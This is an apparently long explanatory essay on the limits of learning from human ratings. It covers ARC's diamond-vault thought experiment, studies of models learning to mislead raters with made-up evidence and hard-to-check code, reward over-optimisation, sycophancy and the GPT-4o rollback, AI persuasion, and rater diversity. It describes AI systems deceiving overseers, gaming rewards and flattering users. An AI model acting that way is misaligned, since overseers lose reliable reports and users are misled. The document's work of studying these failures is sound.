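The chat results also seem inconsistent. The reward model trained with human labels was better at judging difficult chat answers, yet the assistant trained without those labels scored higher on chat. Either a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the resulting assistant will be, as *The Alignment Ceiling* argues, or the Opus grader and RewardBench measure different qualities.

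### Preferences that only people can supply

Wen and colleagues designed one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a developer who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and the researchers counted that poem as the better one. They asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which poem was better but didn't mention the sun in the question. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

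The model could recognise the word "sun", but it had no evidence that anyone cared about it. ICM finds labels that fit an idea the model already connects with the task, and nothing in the training text connects good poetry with this developer's taste.

A person could have supplied the missing information in one sentence, or with a modest number of labelled pairs. Picking one concept out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes only ten bits, but those bits have to come from the person whose preference the model is learning. The raters can't limit the model in such a case, because no answer is better than the one they prefer.

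Many preferences are less private than this one, and a base model may have learned them from text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, such as whether it is polite to leave a job without notice. On one large collection of everyday judgements, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81 per cent of the time for all four open models tested. Training on those labels worked about as well as training on human ones.

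The results were weaker for questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. The smallest Llama model improved only from 52 to 60 per cent on these, compared with from 65 to 86 per cent on everyday questions of right and wrong. Both kinds of question come from a benchmark whose makers recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and dropped questions on which too few of them agreed. The experiment therefore shows that base models have learned moral judgements that such people widely share, but it can't show what ICM would do where they disagree.

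Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. The psychiatrists' disagreement about how explicitly an answer should state an AI's limits shows why, since either standard could produce a coherent set of labels. ICM would tend towards whichever standard the base model could predict more easily, and its score would not depend on which psychiatrist the developer meant to follow.

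## What a model learns where raters cannot tell good answers from bad

Raters who can't tell which of two answers is correct still have to choose one. If they chose at random, training wouldn't change the odds between the two answers. But they are more likely to go by what they can see, such as how confident an answer sounds or how much evidence it seems to offer, and training then rewards that. On this view, a model keeps getting better at convincing raters even after they can no longer judge its answers, whether or not those answers improve.

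Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers wanted a robotic hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The raters knew what grasping is, and a second camera angle would have helped them.

Casper and colleagues think better practice can reduce the problem of missing information. But they think no form of RLHF could fully solve the problem that people can be misled, because a reward based on approval reinforces anything that wins approval.

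### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of this argument is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For any plan, a network predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the outcome in the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out plans that lead to good-looking videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

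To predict that video correctly, the network must in some sense contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Developers could try to extract this information by adding a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can reliably answer these questions only for simple plans they understand, so the developers would train the reporter on those plans and hope that its answers about complicated ones are also honest.

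Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" answers from what the network has inferred about the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer. On simple plans, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only on plans that fool people, where the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone and the human simulator would report that it is safe.

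Errors in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Careful checking can remove this advantage, but even with perfect answers the human simulator scores as well as an honest reporter. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either, because a model that gives the answer people are most likely to believe will say yes, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates.

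The argument doesn't establish which reporter training would produce. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a network would learn to translate directly, since it already has the information. The experiments in which strong models outperformed their weak supervisors give this view some support. But ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects any method for which it can describe a plausible way to fail, even an unlikely one.

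ARC later awarded prizes for proposed solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the network's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, which would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

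Raters face a similar problem when they judge a proof they can't follow. If the model has found a gap that they would miss, an answer that points out the gap may score lower than one that hides it. The argument about the vault only applies where the model has information that people lack. When the model doesn't have the answer, training can still make its guesses more convincing.

### How a rising score can hide falling quality

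Karpathy's example of a model that fills its answers with the word "the" is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao and colleagues studied how quality changes as optimisation continues in a 2022 paper. Quality typically improves at first, levels off and then declines.

The formula for the optimal policy can produce such a curve. In an invented example, the starting model gives poor answers 60 per cent of the time, good answers 39.9 per cent, and wrong answers backed by impressive but made-up evidence 0.1 per cent. Raters can't check the evidence, so they give these wrong answers a reward of 2, while good answers get 1 and poor ones 0. The table shows what happens as β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, falls.

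| β | Average reward | Good answers | Wrong but convincing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 64% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 86% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 72% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 2% | 98% |

At first, tuning mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, because convincing wrong answers are too rare to matter. By the time β is 0.1, almost all the answers are convincing but wrong. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise steadily throughout. Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but the developer would need another way to check the answers to know when to stop.

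A kind of answer that a model gives once in a thousand tries is common enough to come up in training. OpenAI drew 256,000 answers from InstructGPT during tuning, so about 256 of them would have been of that kind.

If only the reward model overrates the made-up evidence, raters who see the policy's latest answers will mark them down, and the developer can retrain the reward model on their choices. But if the raters also believe the evidence, their new ratings will repeat the error.

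### Readers and programmers who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers to test whether tuning makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate.

The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. The second task was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

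The researchers started with two models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained each to imitate good examples, then tuned it with PPO. For the questions they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare two models' answers on a website.

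The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they needed a substitute. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Passing the full set of tests correlated at only 0.49.

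New raters then judged answers from before and after tuning without knowing which were which. To judge answers to the questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups had passed a trial that removed careless applicants, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

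The table gives results for 250 questions and 250 programming problems. All figures are percentages, except those in the approval column, which are changes in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
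| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for questions with the general reward model. After tuning with the specialised reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

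The raters seem to have been as careful after tuning as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times. They spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before tuning) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters made more mistakes after tuning, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The raters' comments help explain what changed. When the starting model argued for a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself or made up evidence that had little to do with the question. The tuned model argued consistently for one side and made up better evidence. In one case it invented quotations about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The tuned model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied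 more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but was tidy enough for a rater to find the mistake.

The researchers also tuned models on true correctness and used 160 of the questions and problems for the comparison. Accuracy went up, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO or tuning in general.

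However, the study covers only two tasks and two small models, and its raters had little time. With an hour for each program, they would probably have caught more errors. The researchers also did not test more or less skilled raters. The programming models trained only on an imitation of how people test code, not on human ratings.

### What a rerun found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a more serious objection. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, their tuned model answered about 98 per cent of the questions with the same letter. They found that the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens during training. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive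 the passages at all.

So the model usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward couldn't depend on it. The model could learn little except how to argue persuasively. The programming task had a milder form of this problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three cases, the one that paired the questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 so that the passages would fit, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent; in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original decline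 therefore also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, since a rater who doesn't read a long document can't reward accuracy either. But hiding most of the passage from the policy is harder to defend, because a model would normally have the document it was asked about. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper mentions neither choice.

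The rerun did not repeat the part with human raters, so those results still stand for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The raters had the full passages, yet arguments tuned to satisfy a judge without the passage also worked on them. Their experiment is fairly good evidence that training can teach persuasion when the reward can't track the truth, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. In the rerun, where the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training mostly made the model more accurate.

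The experiment also doesn't show that the models represented their wrong answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers from the models' activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but did little better than guessing on their own tuned model. That model may have represented its errors in a way that was harder to detect, or not represented them at all. A small model given part of a programming problem could easily write a faulty program without representing the fault.

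### Sycophancy

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had collected to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Tuning against reward models trained on such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful.

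Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with the model, so they could be rating answers that agreed with their own beliefs. A rater who holds a false belief will have trouble noticing when an answer wrongly confirms it. A rater judging someone else's conversation can at least look the claim up, but may still prefer the more agreeable answer because it seems polite.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such preferences make a tuned model more sycophantic than its starting model. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. With light tuning, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Heavier tuning gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards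 can make agreement more common even if answers that correct the user have a higher average reward.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. The agreeing answer then gets a reward about 0.4 points higher. Tuning raises the rate of agreement to 39 per cent with β at 1, and to 96 per cent with β at 0.1. A developer can get a similar effect without training the policy by sampling several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. If agreeing drafts always scored higher, choosing from eight would raise the rate from 30 to 94 per cent.

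Shapira and colleagues add that a starting model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected, because it rarely agrees with the false belief. This holds only for light tuning, since a low enough β can make even a rare answer common.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. In the example, the penalty would be the same 0.4 points. They prove that this is the smallest change to the tuned model that keeps sycophancy from rising. An automatic check could apply the penalty without knowing who is right, since it only has to recognise agreement. But a developer who can't tell which users are mistaken would have to penalise agreement with all of them, including those who are right.

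Higher rewards for agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up. This supports the mechanism, but human preferences aren't the only source of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that base models show it too, and that it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

In the most public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the update had made the model excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. A user may like a flattering answer at first and regret it only after acting on it, and an immediate rating can't reflect that later regret.

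This case may be better evidence about users than about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback by annotators. A paid rater has instructions and no personal stake in the answer. That should make the rater less likely to reward flattery, but it doesn't help a rater who can't tell whether a claim is true.

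### AI systems that out-persuade experts

If training does reward persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the effect stops at roughly the level of a skilled human persuader. Across four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader and were not told which. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

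The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

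The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across groups, the number of factual claims per conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

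People could hardly tell which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. If raters read answers in the same way, they would tend to prefer a longer answer with more claims and would hardly mark it down for false ones.

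But raters have a different job from the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The study measured changes of opinion on policy questions, which have no answer key, and nobody asked the participants to check facts or paid them for accuracy. A rater compares two answers, often from the same model, so persuasiveness affects the reward only when one answer is more persuasive than the other. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade. Their results show that current models can persuade on request, but don't establish that RLHF taught them to or that they do it when a user asks an ordinary question.

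Better-informed raters might be somewhat harder to persuade. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters little for training, because a rater records a preference within minutes of reading the answer.

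## Whether changing the raters changes the model

Many ratings concern questions with no right answer, such as how blunt a reply should be or whether a remark about women is offensive. Raters answer these from taste and values more than knowledge. Some critics of RLHF therefore worry less about raters' ability than about their lack of diversity. In their view, a model trained on ratings from a narrow group is as capable as any other but responds as if everyone shared that group's preferences. If they are right, hiring different raters should produce a different model.

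### What raters are for

Whether a narrow group of raters is a problem depends on why a developer consults them. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have.

On the first account, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. A developer should then hire people who answer as the designers would and drop those who don't. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this account, the raters don't need to represent the public and should probably resemble the designers.

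In the second role, raters supply evidence, and the right choice of raters depends on what the evidence is about. A developer needs experts to judge whether a medical answer is correct, while a representative sample is the obvious choice for finding out what the public finds offensive. For judging whether an answer would do harm, Coyne argues for a diverse pool, since the people who would suffer a harm are often the ones who can foresee it. A diverse pool can look quite different from a representative one. In a representative pool of 100, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have one member, which may be too few to catch a harm that affects only that group.

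Coyne's example of the evidence role is an assistant that Anthropic trained in 2022. The researchers let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose raters mainly for the variety and sophistication of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

In the third role, raters have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's does, and the developer has a reason to follow it even when the developer disagrees. Coyne doubts that any single rater could have this authority. A randomly chosen, representative group might, provided the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

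Developers can undermine one of the raters' roles by hiring for another. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it asked candidates to name the groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech, which treats them as a source of evidence. But it also selected them for agreeing with its researchers, and a candidate who noticed an insult the researchers had missed would have scored lower on that measure.

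The complaint that raters come from narrow groups is therefore valid when they are meant to provide evidence about the public or decide on its behalf. It also depends on different groups' ratings producing different models.

### Separate models for separate groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

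All the prompts were about gender. One was a question about why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed on roughly 85 per cent of them.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. The table lists every difference that was statistically significant.

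| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotyping | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
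| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic, but the percentages are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If a woman had an even chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a comparable man would have about a 45 per cent chance. If a White participant had an even chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a Black participant would have about a 59 per cent chance.

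These seven differences came from 70 comparisons, and all seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less. We would expect about one p-value that low by chance alone, so some of the differences are probably real. Most of the comparisons showed no clear difference, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to train models on each group's ratings. They compared women with men on toxicity. On emotional awareness, they compared liberals with conservatives and White with Black participants. Both sides of each comparison had the same number of ratings. They repeated every comparison with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results.

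Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. (Elsewhere in the paper, these figures are 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.) Each figure compares two tuned models with each other, not with the original model. GPT-4o-mini marked emotional awareness as present or absent in each answer, so a 5-point gap means it found emotional awareness in about five more answers per hundred.

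### Why a divided group can still have an effect

People within each group agreed with one another only modestly. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 for both men and women, so one woman's rating of an answer is a poor guide to another's.

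A group of raters doesn't have to agree internally to affect a model, because training responds to the group's average preference. Suppose two groups differ only slightly, with the first favouring a formal answer over a friendly one in 55 per cent of its choices and the second in 45 per cent. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, tuning with β at 0.1 on the first group's ratings produces a model that gives the formal answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the second group's ratings. If three quarters of the ratings came from the first group and the rest from the second, the model would give the formal answer 73 per cent of the time.

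The default changes only because one group favours the formal answer more than half the time and the other less than half. If the groups favoured it 60 and 55 per cent of the time, both models would nearly always be formal with β at 0.1, and the developer's choice of raters would hardly matter.

The differences in the table of ratings can't by themselves explain the differences between the models. DPO trains a model on which of two answers was rated higher, so a group that rates every answer higher doesn't change what the model learns. Conservatives and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. If the groups' values caused the gap, the groups must also have ranked the answers differently.

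The experiment's results are hard to interpret partly because GPT-4o-mini judged the models. A model trained on conservatives' ratings may have learned less about emotional awareness, or it may have learned an idea of it that differs from the standard GPT-4o-mini applied. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 per cent of the time, but the original groups did not rate the models trained on their own feedback. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that liberal, White or female raters produce better models.

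The other is the lack of a comparison with random groups. Any two sets of ratings will produce slightly different models, even if both come from the same kind of people. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models for that comparison had at most 690 ratings from each side. Repeating the training on seven models shows that the gap doesn't depend on one model, but all seven learned from the same few hundred ratings. Ali and colleagues don't report splitting the White participants at random and training a model on each half, which would have shown how large a gap chance alone can produce.

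### How the choice of raters compares with other choices

In the other three experiments, the researchers kept the raters mixed and changed how they used the ratings. One experiment compared rating scales by converting the original five-point ratings to three or two points. Tuning on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned models, and tuning on two-point ratings lowered it by 19.8. Ali and colleagues call the five-point scale 22 per cent more effective because the reduction was 22 per cent larger. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

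A third experiment compared ways of handling disagreement. The figures are again reductions in toxicity from the untuned models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

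Using every rating had an effect about 53 per cent larger than using only the majority rating. Some of this could be due to the larger number of ratings, since there were about three for each answer and all the raters agreed on only about 15 per cent of answers. But averaging, like taking the majority, gives one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as using every rating.

The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Both methods trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and raised emotional awareness by 8.4, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 2.0 points and raised emotional awareness by 2.9. DPO lowered toxicity by 24.3 points when used for that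 goal alone, so adding the second goal reduced the improvement in toxicity by about a third.

The next table puts the changes on the same scale.

| Change | Toxicity (points) | Emotional awareness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −3.5 | Not significant |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Not significant | +4.9 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Not significant | +4.6 |
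| Five-point scale instead of two-point | −4.4 | Not tested |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | −8.4 | Not tested |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −13.9 | +5.5 |

Changing the group of raters made about as much difference as changing the rating scale. For toxicity, it made much less difference than changing how the researchers combined the ratings or trained on them. The prompts were all about gender, a topic on which men and women might differ more than they would on recipes.

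Ali and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and history. The test was meant to check the models' basic ability, not to compare groups of raters. Qwen3-14B answered 60.3 per cent correctly when trained on liberals' ratings and 57.5 per cent when trained on conservatives' ratings. Llama-3-8B did better with conservatives' ratings, by 55.8 to 54.2 per cent. Across the seven models, the liberal version scored higher four times and the conservative version three times. The gaps were never more than 3 points, and with 1,000 questions each score could easily be off by that much. The ratings may have changed the models' manner, but there is no sign that either side's raters made them more knowledgeable.

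### Whose views finished models resemble

Researchers can also check whose views a finished model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 by comparing models' answers with American opinion surveys. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a similar study by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align most closely with people who are Western, white, college-educated and relatively young.

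A model may resemble young graduates in rich countries because they are overrepresented among its raters or because they wrote a disproportionate share of its pretraining text. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the ratings and keep the base model the same, as Ali and colleagues did. PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about the South African president, was designed to collect representative and individual feedback, which could support more experiments of that kind.

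New raters can also make little difference if the answers they see are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. Ali and colleagues report that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's did, which limits how much variety a preference dataset can capture. Suppose someone asks whether to spend their savings on a year of travel, and both of the model's answers recommend a pension. A rater who would have recommended the trip can only choose between two answers that recommend the pension.

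### Raters who chose alike and models that did not follow them

Different groups of raters don't always have different preferences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, what someone should do in about 2,260 everyday dilemmas. Ten people judged each dilemma, which had one option that expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and one that went against it.

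Men chose the empathetic option 43 per cent of the time and women 41 per cent. American and English raters both chose it 42 per cent of the time. Even the largest gaps were small. One of the largest was by age, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic option 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 per cent in the older groups. A developer who replaced the men with women, or the Americans with English people, would have got nearly the same averages.

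But groups with similar averages can still make different choices. If men favoured empathy towards colleagues and women favoured it towards relatives, both could choose the empathetic option equally often while disagreeing about most of the dilemmas. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't break the results down by politics or ethnicity, the two divisions associated with the largest gaps between models in Ali and colleagues' experiment. They also didn't train a model on these choices, so the study can't show how the remaining differences would affect one.

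They compared people's choices with the advice of 25 language models, each told to recommend one of the two options. When people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time. This is roughly what tuning with a low β would produce from a small majority. More surprisingly, models from different developers tended to favour the same option. Agreement across ten of them never fell below 83 per cent, even on the dilemmas that divided people evenly.

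If each developer's raters gave its model distinctive values, the models should differ more than this. Their agreement suggests a common cause. The developers may train on much of the same text, hire similar raters or give them similar instructions, but the comparison can't show which matters most.

The models also sometimes went against a clear majority of people, and even some of the most capable did so in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. In one dilemma, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team. Nine out of ten raters would have advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. In another, a person had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, although all the raters said to wait.

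The mismatch shows that a model's defaults can differ noticeably from what ordinary American and British adults would choose. It doesn't show that training failed to instil the actual raters' preferences, because these people had not rated answers for either model. The raters might have liked the bolder advice, or their instructions might have favoured it.

### Values that come from pretraining

A base model learns a good deal about values before any rater sees its answers. Alizadeh and colleagues showed this by drawing moral judgements from base models without human labels. A reward model built from a copy of the language model can inherit its leanings. If a new answer is unlike any the raters compared, its score has to depend on what that copy had already learned.

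The tuned model also inherits the base model's tendencies. Suppose a base model recommends honesty about fear nine times in ten, and 55 per cent of raters' choices favour composure. Even with the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the tuned model would recommend composure only 45 per cent of the time. Someone looking at the tuned model might conclude that its raters preferred honesty, although most of their choices favoured composure.

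Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ghost Annotator* that pretraining explains a bias they found in judgements of offensive content. They had four small Llama and Qwen models rate collections of online posts, then compared the models with people who had rated one of those collections. They calculated how unexpected each person's ratings were according to the model, and summarised the results for each person in three numbers. They summarised each model in a similar way, using only the posts where its rating differed from every person's. They considered a model and a person more alike the closer their summaries were.

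If a model resembled every group equally, about 25 per cent of each group would be among the quarter of people closest to it. When the researchers based the models' summaries on three other collections of posts, the lowest share among the ten groups compared was 21 to 22 per cent, for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and the highest was 28 or 29 per cent, for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

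The young African men were also the largest of these groups, with 169 people, and Lai and colleagues conclude from this that adding more raters from a group won't be enough to bring models closer to it. But the models had not trained on these people's ratings, so the size of the group couldn't have influenced what the models learned. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer did train on those ratings.

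The argument that pretraining is the cause relies on the result being consistent across two families of models and three collections. But the figures for a given group were almost identical every time, which might also mean that three numbers are too few to tell the models apart. When the researchers based the summaries on the same collection that the people had rated, the pattern did not hold. One of the Llama models was then closer than average to the young African men, 27 per cent of whom were in the quarter of people nearest to it. Lai and colleagues present pretraining as a hypothesis and did not test it.

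### Whether raters taught models to "delve"

Chatbots became known for using words such as "delve" far more often than most people do. A popular explanation is that developers hired many raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where these words are more common in formal English.

Raters could plausibly change a model's vocabulary this way, because even a very small preference could be enough. If raters chose the version of an answer containing "delve" 52 per cent of the time, and the starting model wrote both versions equally often, tuning with β at 0.1 would make the model use the word 69 per cent of the time. Raters who write demonstrations can pass on their vocabulary more directly.

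But for this explanation to hold, raters from that country must also have done a large share of the work on the model and favoured answers that contained the word. The model might instead use "delve" often for reasons unrelated to dialect. Raters anywhere could prefer the word because it makes an answer sound polished, or the base model might associate it with essays and reports, which many users ask for.

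The available information about raters doesn't show whether changing them changes the model. InstructGPT's raters were mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, but later models may have had quite different ones. Lai and colleagues found that the models they tested were furthest from young African men. This doesn't necessarily count against the idea that raters influence a model's vocabulary, because people can use the same words and still disagree about what is offensive. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, each on ratings from speakers of a different dialect, then compare how often each copy uses particular words.

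### Tired or distressed raters

The same person may also choose differently on a bad day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, perhaps leading them to rate immediate emotional reassurance more highly. Individual moods would mostly average out like other random errors, but conditions that affected many raters in the same way for months would not.

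Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, but have not measured an effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, not from people who compare a chatbot's answers. Some workers may move between the two jobs, but preference datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had read before comparing answers.

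## What training does with disagreement between raters

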